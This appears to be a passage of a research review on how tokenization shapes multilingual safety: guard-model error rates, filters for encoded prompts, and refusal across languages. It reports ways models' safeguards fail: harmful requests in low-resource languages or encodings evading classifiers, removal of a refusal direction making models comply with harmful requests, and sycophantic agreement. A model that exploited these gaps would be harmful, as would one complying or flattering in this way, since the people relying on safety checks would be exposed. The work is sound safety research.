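Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts. These are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Each vector is a feature, and some features are active only for a recognizable topic or type of word. To find which features belong to a language, researchers measure how often each one is active, usually as a share of tokens.

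Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 that were specific to one of 15 languages. To count as specific to a language, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, and its rate in every other language had to be less than half as high.

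Suppose a feature is active three times in a 20-token English sentence and three times in its 50-token Hindi translation. Its rate is 15% in English and 6% in Hindi, so it would count as specific to English even though it is active the same number of times in both sentences. Conversely, a feature that is active whenever a word is unfinished would be common in Hindi and rare in English, so it could count as specific to Hindi.

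Some of the 540 features seem to be specific to their languages. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed a language's features, the model became worse at predicting that language, with relatively little effect on others. But the 540 could include features that met the selection rule only because of segmentation, and the rule could have excluded others.

*LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) measures the share of text segments, rather than tokens, in which a feature is active. In the example, the rate would be 100% in both languages. This measure can't distinguish a feature that is active once in a segment from one that is active throughout. Activations per translated sentence would preserve that difference without depending on the number of tokens.

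Comparisons of feature strength raise the same issue. In *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) compared feature activations on translated phrases in Gemma 2 2B. In one early layer, activations were 26% lower in a group of five languages, including Hindi and Malayalam, than in Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian. They interpret this gap as weaker encoding of languages with fewer resources.

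They averaged over each phrase's tokens for a related measure of similarity, but don't say how they combined tokens for the features. If they averaged for the features too, 36% more tokens per phrase in the weaker group would be enough to produce the whole gap. They then fine-tuned the model to bring the activations closer to English. Activations for Malayalam rose by 88%, but accuracy on a science test rose by only 1.4 points from near chance. Feature strength is evidently a poor measure of what the model can do in a language.

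Segmentation can also change which features are active. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary* (2026) examined first-layer features in a small GPT-2 that each respond to a single token. Two-thirds of them corresponded to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, and few corresponded to the most common tokens. A word that is one token in English may therefore have its own feature while its translation, split into common letters, activates others, and normalizing the counts cannot correct for this.

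### The same English words in different models

Representations can also differ when the segmentation is identical. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages. All of them used Llama 3.2's unmodified tokenizer, and the researchers confirmed that the tokenizer files were identical, so every English word had the same tokens in every model.

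The researchers compared the positions of 1,000 English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" lies between "red" and "white". Separately trained models use different internal coordinates, so they first rotated one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 other words. As a baseline, they measured how much English-only models differed when nothing but the random seed changed.

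| Held equal | English documents | Baseline difference | Median excess in bilingual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | shared | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | separate | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training | shared | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training | separate | 3.20 | 0.32 |

The difference exceeded the baseline in all 32 comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that learning another language changes how a model represents English concepts. Segmentation cannot explain this result, but the excess over the baseline is only 7% to 17% of what a new random seed produces.

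The cause of the excess is also less certain than the researchers suggest. When the amount of English was equal, the bilingual model had trained for twice as long as the English-only model. Doubling the training of English-only models raised the baseline from 2.26 to 3.20, so longer training alone could produce an excess of 0.16. When total training was equal, the bilingual model had seen half as much English. Comparing English-only models trained for different lengths of time would show how much of the excess these imbalances explain. They also trained each bilingual model only once.

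The paper emphasizes that the excess was much larger in contextual activations (0.386) than in the embeddings that enter the first layer (0.014). But the baseline is also about 20 times larger for contextual activations, so the excess is about 14% of the baseline for activations and 11% for embeddings.

*Double Trouble* therefore gives some evidence that training data can move concepts even when every token is the same, so training data could plausibly explain some of the differences between assistant directions. The paper can't show how much training data contributes to those differences, because it compares one language across small models, while Yoo and colleagues compared many languages within a large model.

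## Moderation classifiers and input filters

Companies that run chatbots often screen messages with a moderation classifier, which labels each one safe or unsafe. Many of these classifiers are small language models, called guard models, that read the user's prompt, the chatbot's reply or both. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through.

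Tokenization can change a classifier's decision on the same content in four ways. The classifier may cut off the text at a token limit, receive rare tokens that it has barely been trained on, or average its evidence over all the tokens. Its developers may also apply one threshold to languages with different ranges of scores.

### Text beyond the token limit

Most guard models read at most 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at a time, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, Preetham S and Lenin, 2026), which describes an open guard model for prompts. Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens, and a message takes 600 tokens in English and 1,800 in a language with a token premium of 3. The message might end with a harmful request, or it might quote an abusive text and explain at the end that the quotation is for a lesson on bullying.

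| | English | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600 | 1,800 |
| Share the classifier reads | 100% | 56% |
| Harmful request at the end | flagged | passed (false negative) |
| Quoted abuse, explained at the end | passed | flagged (false positive) |

Single questions are rarely long enough to be truncated. The translated prompts in HaloGuard 1.0's training data, for example, had a median length of 51 tokens and a maximum of 553. Truncation matters more for documents and long conversations.

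HaloGuard 1.0 can split a long input into overlapping windows and flag the whole input if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, a safe 10,000-token English document takes about four windows, while a translation with three times as many tokens takes 14. If each window had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the guard would wrongly flag the English document 8% of the time and the translation 25%. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the real difference would be smaller. Splitting still reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and both effects are largest in the languages with the longest sequences.

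Moderation rules that count tokens can treat languages unequally. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that reads replies as a chatbot writes them. Its multilingual version flags a reply once three tokens in a row score at least 0.675. Three tokens might be three words in English but only part of one word in a language that the tokenizer splits into smaller pieces. A reply in that language also takes more tokens, which gives more chances for three high scores in a row. The rule can't flag a reply of one or two tokens, so it could miss a one-word answer in English but catch its translation.

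### Unfamiliar pieces and averaged evidence

Tokens that were rare in training have poorly trained embeddings, which carry little information a classifier can use. Some older tokenizers replace anything outside their vocabulary with a single unknown token, so an insult and a greeting can become identical inputs. Tokenizers that fall back on bytes avoid this loss, but the classifier then has to recognize words from bytes that may each encode only part of a letter.

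mBERT's vocabulary has almost no letters of the Ge'ez script, which Amharic and Tigrinya use. Al Kautsar and Koto (2025), in *Parallel Tokenizers*, gave the model a new vocabulary and trained it further on 13 languages. Its emotion classification score rose from 30.1 to 56.7 on a test in Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo, but only from 48.5 to 50.5 on a test in five languages with Latin script. Unknown tokens in the Ge'ez text probably explain much of this contrast, though the extra training text must have raised the scores too.

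Averaging can dilute the evidence of harm, as it diluted concept directions in the previous section. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) averages Llama 3.3's activations over all the tokens of a prompt and passes the result to a small classifier. If only a few tokens signal harm, a classifier trained only on English would tend to miss harmful prompts in languages whose text is split into more tokens.

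Verma and colleagues reduced this risk by training on translations into half of their 73 languages (53 natural and 20 artificial, such as ciphers). Accuracy averaged 86% in the natural languages. It tended to be higher in languages where Llama recognized sentiment better, but either fragmentation or a lack of training text could lower both scores. Some of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them.

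### One threshold for every language

A guard usually gives each text a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold its developers chose. In this example, a guard with a threshold of 0.5 scores four harmless and four harmful messages in English and their translations into two other languages.

| | Harmless | Harmful | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
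| Language A | 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Language B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In each of the three languages, the guard scores every harmful message higher than every harmless one. Thresholds of 0.25 in language A and 0.75 in language B would remove all the errors.

Observed error rates give a rough test of whether a language difference is only a shift in the guard's scores. A shift raises either false positives or false negatives and tends to lower the other. If both rates are higher than in English, the guard is also worse at telling harmful from harmless text, and moving the threshold cannot bring both down to the English level.

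Dilution could cause a downward shift, but shifts also arise from causes other than the tokenizer. The training data for HaloGuard 1.0 at first included translations of only its harmful half. The guard learned to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Chinese needs few more tokens than English in most current tokenizers, so fragmentation is an unlikely cause of this error.

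### Filters based on token statistics

Some filters classify prompts by how the tokenizer splits them. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes one for detecting prompts that hide their content in a cipher or other encoding. A tokenizer has few long tokens for such text, so the average number of characters per token drops. The filter flags any prompt whose average is below a cut-off.

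They set the cut-offs on about 20,000 English prompts and encoded copies of them. The values range from 2.69 characters per token for Qwen3 to 2.92 for GPT-4o, and the filter was more than 99% accurate with all four tokenizers they tried. The greeting from the first section shows what happens in other languages:

| GPT-4o tokenizer | English | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 82 | 87 | 34 |
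| Tokens | 24 | 31 | 24 |
| Characters per token | 3.42 | 2.81 | 1.42 |
| Verdict with a cut-off of 2.92 | passed | flagged | flagged |

Hindi falls below the cut-off because of its extra tokens. Chinese has as many tokens as English but far fewer characters, so the filter penalizes compact writing as well as text split into many tokens.

Zychlinski and Kainan report the same problem, in that the filter becomes much worse at separating encoded prompts from ordinary Chinese and Arabic. To address it, they add a second check with GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits most non-Latin characters into bytes. The Chinese 你好吗 has three characters but takes six GPT-2 tokens. Each token decoded separately yields at least one character, often a meaningless one, so the decoded tokens contain more characters in total than the original text. The extra characters indicate that the text is in another script rather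 than encoded English.

The remedy worked for Arabic and Chinese, the only other languages the paper reports. It would not help a language written in plain Latin letters that the tokenizer splits into many short tokens, because such text produces no such excess. One English passage in the paper averages 4.8 characters per token with GPT-4o's tokenizer. A translation of the same length would fall below the cut-off if it needed more than about 1.6 times as many tokens. The second check reduces false positives in Arabic and Chinese, but the paper reports no tests on encoded text in other scripts, so there is no evidence that the filter protects users of those two languages.

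The paper also applies the cut-off to five-token windows to find encoded passages inside ordinary text. A single foreign name could fill such a window.

Perplexity filters, which flag text above a set perplexity, have the opposite bias because fragmentation lowers perplexity. With GPT-2's perplexities from *Apples to Apples?*, a filter with a limit of 100 would flag a typical English sentence if its total negative log-likelihood rose by 18%, but a typical Russian sentence only if its total doubled. A characters-per-token filter could therefore flag Russian text as too fragmented even though the same text has unusually low perplexity.

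### Error rates of current guard models

PolyGuardPrompts is the standard multilingual test for guards. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) created it in *PolyGuard* by translating about 1,700 English conversations into 16 languages. The two HaloGuard papers report both kinds of error on it, but their rates are not comparable because HaloGuard 1.0 classifies the prompts and HaloGuard 2.0 classifies the replies.

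| False positives / false negatives (%) | HaloGuard 1.0, 0.8B | HaloGuard 1.0, 4B | HaloGuard 2.0, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 / 0.3 | 16.1 / 0.3 | 4.7 / 4.6 |
| Other European languages | 16.2 / 1.0 | 12.7 / 1.3 | 5.2 / 5.8 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 / 1.4 | 17.6 / 1.9 | 6.0 / 7.5 |
| Arabic | 22.9 / 2.0 | 17.8 / 2.6 | 6.2 / 7.4 |
| Thai | 62.7 / 8.7 | 52.6 / 12.0 | 10.0 / 12.0 |
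| Hindi | 68.5 / 5.8 | 60.7 / 9.3 | 12.8 / 22.2 |

Both error rates are higher in Hindi and Thai than in English for all three guards, so a badly placed threshold can't be the only problem. Because only about 17% of the replies in the test are harmful, false positives can make up a large share of the flagged replies. HaloGuard 2.0's rates imply that about 45% of the Hindi replies it flagged were harmless, compared with 20% in English. Its real error rates may be higher, because the developers generated some of its training data from its mistakes on this same test.

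*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the higher false-positive rates in Indian and Southeast Asian languages to thin training coverage, noting that harmful examples make up 28.7% of the training data for Indian languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian ones, compared with 45.4% for English. But the share is even lower, at 25.4%, for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, whose false-positive rate is close to that of English, so the share of harmful examples is a poor explanation.

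Tokenization could contribute to the gap between languages, since Hindi and Thai are the only two of the 17 written in abugidas, which tokenizers often fragment. But both guards build on Qwen3.5, whose training data probably also has less text in Hindi and Thai than in most of the other languages. Qwen3.5's tokenizer no longer splits words at vowel signs, which removes one major cause of fragmentation in Hindi. These results can't show how much of the gap comes from the tokenizer.

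Other evaluations have the same limitation. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

| F1 on RTP-LX | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 90.2 | 85.2 | 75.7 |
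| Qwen3Guard 4B | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 |

A low F1 can come from false positives or false negatives. *SingGuard* (2026) finds that several guards fail mainly by missing harmful prompts in other languages, while nearly everything they flag is harmful. People can exploit these gaps to evade a classifier, so a high false-negative rate in one language is a risk to everyone.

Comparisons between guards with the same tokenizer are more informative. The gap between English and Arabic is 14.5 points for the smaller Qwen3Guard and 3.7 for the larger one. HaloGuard 2.0's multilingual version missed 31.7% of harmful replies, averaged over languages, before a second phase of training and 7.5% after it. A larger model or further training can therefore remove much of a gap without changing the tokenizer. Fragmentation may still have made the task harder.

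Some of the apparent errors may also come from the test's labels, because Kumar and colleagues copied each English label to its translations. When they had people judge 50 examples per language, the majority verdicts on the original and the translation agreed closely (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Individual annotators agreed with each other much less (0.46), so many cases are unclear in any language.

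### Hate speech with two tokenizers

Al Kautsar and Koto's study is the only one here that varied the tokenizer. They trained two models from scratch on Wikipedia text in 13 low-resource languages. One model used a shared tokenizer, and the other used a separate tokenizer for each language, which lowered average fertility from 1.89 to 1.57 tokens per word. They also aligned the separate vocabularies, so that "eat" and its Hausa equivalent "ci" had the same embedding.

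They then fine-tuned both models to detect hate speech in eight African languages, with these average F1 scores:

| Fine-tuning data | Shared tokenizer | Separate tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| 10% | 59.8 | 60.2 |
| 1% | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| All, except the language tested | 37.3 | 40.7 |

With all the data, the tokenizer made almost no difference, and none of the first three differences is statistically significant. The larger gain in the last row suggests that separate tokenizers help a model apply what it learned from other languages.

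If shorter sequences were responsible, the languages whose fertility fell most should have gained most. They didn't:

| | Fertility, shared → separate | F1 change, all data | F1 change, no data in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 2.61 → 1.83 | +0.7 | −2.8 |
| Amharic | 2.43 → 1.82 | +0.2 | +4.1 |
| Igbo | 1.54 → 1.50 | +2.3 | +6.2 |
| Hausa | 1.38 → 1.33 | +1.4 | +5.8 |

Igbo and Hausa gained the most, although their fertility (tokens per word) hardly changed. Shared embeddings are a more likely reason than fragmentation, since they let the model use what it learns about a word in one language when it processes another. The separate-tokenizer model also had an additional embedding for each language and trained at twice the learning rate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of fragmentation.

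Truncation may have favored the separate tokenizers. The researchers cut off every text after 128 tokens, which is about 49 words of Tigrinya with the shared tokenizer and 70 with Tigrinya's own tokenizer. When they started from mBERT instead of from scratch, the shared tokenizer scored slightly higher, 71.3 to 70.1.

The study therefore gives little reason to think that fragmentation of this size harms hate-speech detection. It does not show whether much larger differences would, such as Qwen3's premium of 4.56 for Hindi, and it does not report false positives and false negatives separately. A more direct test would give a guard the same prompts in their canonical segmentation and in finer ones, and count how many verdicts change in each direction.

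### Separate thresholds for each language

Setting a separate threshold for each language can equalize either the false positive rate or the false negative rate across languages. It can equalize both only if the guard separates harmful from harmless text equally well in every language, as in the example with eight messages.

HaloGuard 2.0 is far from that point. If its scores for harmful and harmless replies were normally distributed with the same spread, raising the Hindi threshold to cut the false-positive rate from 12.8% to the English 4.7% would increase the share of harmful replies it misses from 22% to about 41%. Under the same assumption, lowering the threshold to match the English false-negative rate would make it flag about 41% of harmless Hindi replies. Developers have to choose which error rate to equalize, and Hindi users then face more errors of the other kind.

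Setting the thresholds also requires labeled examples in each language. PolyGuardPrompts has about 284 harmful replies per language, so an estimate of the Hindi false-negative rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

*HaloGuard 2.0* argues against tuning thresholds to each test set, because in actual use there is no way to tell which test set a message resembles. It reports that such tuning inflates average F1 by about three points. The objection applies less to tuning by language, because software can usually identify a message's language. Identification is harder for short or mixed-language messages, and the paper acknowledges that its guard only partly covers mixed-language input.

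Separate cut-offs for each language would prevent many false positives in filters based on token statistics. But they can't help when the tokenizer gives ordinary and encoded text similar statistics. Qwen3's tokenizer splits ordinary Gujarati almost into single characters, so encoded Gujarati could hardly have fewer characters per token than ordinary Gujarati.

### Translating into English first

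Another approach is to translate every message into English and classify the translation. The classifier's input then has English token counts and familiar tokens, and a single threshold only has to work for English. But the translator also tokenizes the original message, so any harm from fragmentation may occur during translation instead.

The developers of HaloGuard 1.0 met several kinds of translation error when they translated English prompts into 46 other languages for training:

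- Translators refused to translate harmful prompts, typically 5% to 20% of them, depending on the language.
- Some translations softened a harmful request or reduced it to a summary.
- One system fell into repetitive loops in more than 27% of its Yorùbá output.
- Slang and terse requests came back as polished, formal sentences.

Most of these translation errors would make a harmful message look harmless and cause a false negative. The developers could discard bad translations, but a filter has to classify every message. If it blocks whatever the translator refuses or garbles, it will also block some harmless messages, producing false positives.

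Checking the translations automatically is also difficult in the languages where it is most needed. In a small Amharic trial, a language model rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts that manual review found accurate. All these figures are for translation out of English, but a filter would translate into English, which may be easier.

Whether it helps to translate prompts into English before classifying them depends on how well the classifier already works in the original language. HaloGuard 1.0's smaller version flags 68.5% of harmless Hindi prompts and misses 5.8% of harmful ones, compared with 22.1% and 0.3% in English. If translation made one in ten harmful Hindi prompts look safe and changed nothing else, translating first would lower the false-positive rate to about 22% but raise the false-negative rate to about 10%. In French and German, where the classifier already performs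 about as well as in English, translating first with the same error rate would make its results worse overall.

PolyGuardPrompts would probably make this approach look better than it is. Its Hindi prompts are translations from English, so translating them back should be easier than translating messages written by Hindi speakers, with their slang, spelling mistakes and borrowed words. A fair test would use messages originally written in each language and labeled by people who speak it.

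## Refusal rates and unsafe answers across languages

Developers also train chatbots themselves to refuse dangerous requests. Many studies find that models refuse these requests less often in languages with little training text. Those languages also tend to need more tokens for the same content, so tokenization is a plausible cause.

### Refusals, harmful answers and deflections

A model can respond to a harmful request in three ways:

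- Refusal: It declines to help. The refusal rate is the share of requests that it declines.
- Harmful answer: It provides what the user asked for. The share of harmful answers is called the attack success rate.
- Deflection: It neither refuses nor helps, usually because it misunderstood the request.

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, use these labels in a benchmark of harmful requests in English and seven African languages. Their results show how an incapable model can look safe:

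| | Refused | Harmful answer | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 56.3% | 39.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5, six African languages | 17.8% | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| Average of 16 models, English | 78.1% | 15.8% | 6.1% |
| Average of 16 models, six African languages | 62.7% | 17.2% | 20.1% |

A model that understood nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that a model is safe. GPT-3.5's attack success rate was no higher in the African languages than in English, but when deflections are excluded, it gave a harmful answer 68% of the time in the African languages and 41% in English.

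Better comprehension can raise the attack success rate. On one set of Amharic prompts, Grok-3 deflected 50% of requests, while the newer Grok-4.3 deflected 27%. Harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%, although refusals rose more, from 37% to 54%.

Many studies label responses only as refusals or non-refusals. Deflections then count as safety failures, which makes an incapable model look dangerous.

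### Amharic and Hausa

For part of the benchmark, three native speakers of each language labeled 250 answers from five models. Akinode and colleagues consider Amharic and Hausa similar in resources, but Hausa uses Latin letters and Amharic uses the Ge'ez script:

| | Refused | Harmful answer | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

Attacks in Amharic succeed less than half as often as attacks in Hausa, but only because the models misunderstood most Amharic requests. Akinode and colleagues suggest that the script is the main reason. Citing Lundin and colleagues, they note that tokenizers split Ge'ez text much more finely than Latin text, which may make it harder for models to understand. They present this as a hypothesis and did not measure token counts. Amharic is also their only language in a non-Latin script, so another difference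 between Amharic and the other languages could be responsible.

The hypothesis also has trouble with the differences between types of prompt. The benchmark has direct translations of an English test set, versions of the same prompts adapted to African settings, and new prompts that people in Nigeria wrote in English for translation. These are averages over nine models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

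| Refused / harmful / deflected (%) | Amharic | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translations | 82 / 11 / 7 | 78 / 14 / 9 |
| Adapted prompts | 60 / 18 / 22 | 63 / 19 / 18 |
| New prompts | 47 / 16 / 37 | 63 / 20 / 17 |

On direct translations, the models refused slightly more often in Amharic than in Hausa and deflected about equally often. Tokenizers split Amharic into many tokens in all three prompt sets, so fragmentation alone cannot explain a gap that is large in only one of them. The new prompts mention local places and institutions, and their writers worked in a country where people speak Hausa but not Amharic, so adapting the prompts to Ethiopia may have changed them more than adapting them for Hausa speakers. Fragmentation could still contribute if tokenizers split Ethiopian names into especially many tokens.

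Mixing English into the new Amharic prompts lowered GPT-4o's deflection rate from 44% to 27%. Refusals rose from 39% to 53%, and harmful answers rose by two points. The English words are split into fewer tokens, but they are also better represented in the training text, so the change could come from less fragmentation, more training text, or both.

### The fragmentation hypothesis

Safety training uses mostly English text, in which a word such as "bomb" is a single token. One hypothesis is that if a tokenizer splits the equivalent word in another language into several tokens, the model may not treat it as harmful and may answer a request it would refuse in English.

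If that is right, the model's activations should carry little or no sign that the request is harmful. Among languages with similar amounts of training text, refusal rates should also be lower in those where the tokenizer splits words into more pieces.

Splitting the same request into different tokens can weaken refusal even in English, so segmentation can affect refusal when the language and training stay the same. But, as in Ghosh and Jyothi's tests, part of the effect may occur because the new segmentation is unfamiliar to the model.

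### Refusal in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) ran the best test so far of whether models recognize harm. They gave three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl pages. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was a refusal.

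| Harmful requests refused | Above 1% | 0.1% to 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

They then built a harmfulness direction from the ten languages in the first group. A request's harmfulness score is how far its activation lies along this direction. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, the refusal rate for harmful requests in those languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects whether the models refuse.

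The same direction separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. AUC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, and 0.5 is chance.

Harmful requests in the least-resourced languages scored lower on average. This shift resembles the one for language A in the moderation example, where a threshold set for English was too high. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, and languages with less training text needed a larger addition.

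Aziz and colleagues used this to develop a fix. They trained a small classifier on activations, mostly from the ten well-resourced languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. They added the direction when the classifier labeled a request harmful and removed it otherwise. In the six least-resourced languages, refusals rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from about 10% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

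### What the harmfulness scores rule out

These results rule out the strongest form of the fragmentation hypothesis, which holds that the activations contain no information about harm when words are split. The repair also shows that much of the gap can be closed without a new tokenizer.

The paper's title overstates the evidence, because a lower score means a weaker representation of harm. After the repair, 94% of Gemma's remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier had labeled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly labeled harmful but the model still didn't refuse.

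High AUC may also overstate how well the models recognize harm. The harmful requests come from collections of attack prompts and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two groups differ in topic and style. A model could separate them by recognizing a few words without understanding the request.

Fragmentation could still explain part of the downward shift in the scores. Aziz and colleagues read the activations at the last token, so averaging over more tokens can't have lowered the scores. But a model might get a weaker signal from a word split into six tokens than from a word kept as one, in which case fragmentation would be a mediator. Scarce training text could also weaken the signal.

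The study never measured fertility, but its results by language allow a rough check. Swahili and Yoruba use Latin letters, while the other four least-resourced languages have scripts that tokenizers usually split much more finely:

| Harmful requests refused | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9% | 38.6% | 86.2% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% | 20.8% | 66.6% |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 9.8% | 72.7% |
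| Burmese | 29.5% | 40.2% | 54.9% |
| Khmer | 31.1% | 44.8% | 74.3% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% | 40.9% | 67.0% |

Qwen and Llama refused less often in Swahili than in Burmese, Khmer or Sinhala, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Gemma fits the hypothesis better, since it refused most often in Swahili. Qwen and Llama refused least often in Amharic, but Gemma did not. Six languages are too few to settle the question, but fragmentation is clearly not the main factor in every model.

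Some of the non-refusals must be deflections, because the judge was instructed to count garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in Amharic, Qwen scored 26%, about what guessing would give. Its answers to the 96% of harmful Amharic requests it didn't refuse were therefore unlikely to be very useful.

The study also limited answers to 128 tokens. With Llama 3's premium of 8.50 for Khmer, that holds about as much content as 15 English tokens, barely enough for a polite refusal. An answer that began by restating the request would be cut off before the refusal, and the judge would probably count it as a non-refusal. Truncation would lower refusal rates most in the languages that need the most tokens for the same content. It can't be the main reason for the gap, since Llama refused more often in Khmer than in Swahili. Limiting answers by sentences instead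 of tokens would remove this effect.

### Other studies of how models refuse

The requests in that study extend a set from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that a direction built from English requests controls refusal in 13 other languages. Directions built from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well. Removing any of these directions made three models comply with roughly 90% or more of harmful requests in nearly every language. Tokenizers often fragment Thai, so fragmentation did not prevent the models from forming a usable refusal direction.

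Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests in languages other than English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

| Llama 3.1 8B | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
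| Harmful requests it complied with | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 82.9% |

This measure of separation predicts refusal poorly. Yoruba has the best score after English but by far the worst compliance rate, while German has the lowest score and a compliance rate near English's. Fragmentation doesn't explain the scores, since German has relatively few tokens per word and Thai usually has many.

The disagreement with Aziz and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the silhouette score uses distances in every dimension of the activations, while a harmfulness score uses only one direction. Two groups can overlap heavily overall and still be easy to tell apart along that direction.

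In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) reduced the problem of mismatched topics by pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar structure and length, changing only the harmful phrase. They translated both into 17 languages. Simple classifiers could still detect harm from the activations of three models in most languages, with an AUC of at least 0.85. In the later layers, detection fell close to chance for Yoruba and Zulu.

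Both languages use Latin letters, so an unfamiliar script can't be the reason. Fragmentation could be, since Yoruba has a high token premium, but so could a lack of training text. Swahili is another exception. Qwen failed to refuse 96% of harmful requests in Swahili, and Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, failed to refuse 95%. These rates are higher than in several languages with less training text. Ifebi and colleagues count every non-refusal as a successful attack. They discarded answers that were very short or in the wrong language, but a fluent answer to the wrong question would still count as a success.

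Sarvam-30B, a model from a company that designs tokenizers for Indian languages, shows the same weakness. Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied it in English and five Indian languages in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. In a middle layer, the model represented harmfulness in nearly the same direction in English and the Indian languages (cosine similarity 0.90), but the English vector was 1.5 to 1.7 times as long, so the signal was weaker outside English.

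Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at every step, 65% of the harmful answers they tested became refusals, and the intervention made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests. Adding the direction once had no lasting effect. They conclude that the gap arises after the model has detected harm, and point to the late layers, where the parts of the network most associated with harm hardly overlap between English and the Indian languages.

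This makes it less likely that the model simply fails to recognize split words. But the signal is weaker outside English, so there could still be a problem at the detection stage. None of these four studies of activations measured fertility, so they show where refusal fails but not how much tokenization contributes.

### Does fertility drive sycophancy?

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) did measure fertility in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, which studies a different kind of unsafe answer. They tested whether six models agree with users' opinions in 38 languages, using prompts on 33 topics, from diets to illegal activities. In one prompt, a user who plans to evade taxes asks the model to agree that taxation is theft.

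For each prompt, the researchers supplied one answer that agreed and one that disagreed, and recorded which one the model assigned a higher probability. The models did not generate any answers themselves. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing answer had the higher probability.

| Sycophancy rate | High-resource | Low-resource | "Zero-shot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
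| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia are the "zero-shot" languages, which are nearly absent from instruction training. Shah and colleagues report that fertility correlates strongly with sycophancy in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, and they call fertility a "structural driver" of this failure.

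The researchers base their causal argument on Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. Both models do about as well in the low-resource languages, many of them Indian, as in the high-resource ones, but much worse in the zero-shot languages. The researchers credit tokenizers that handle Indian scripts efficiently, but they also say that both models had specialized training data for these languages. Either the tokenizers or the data could therefore explain the contrast.

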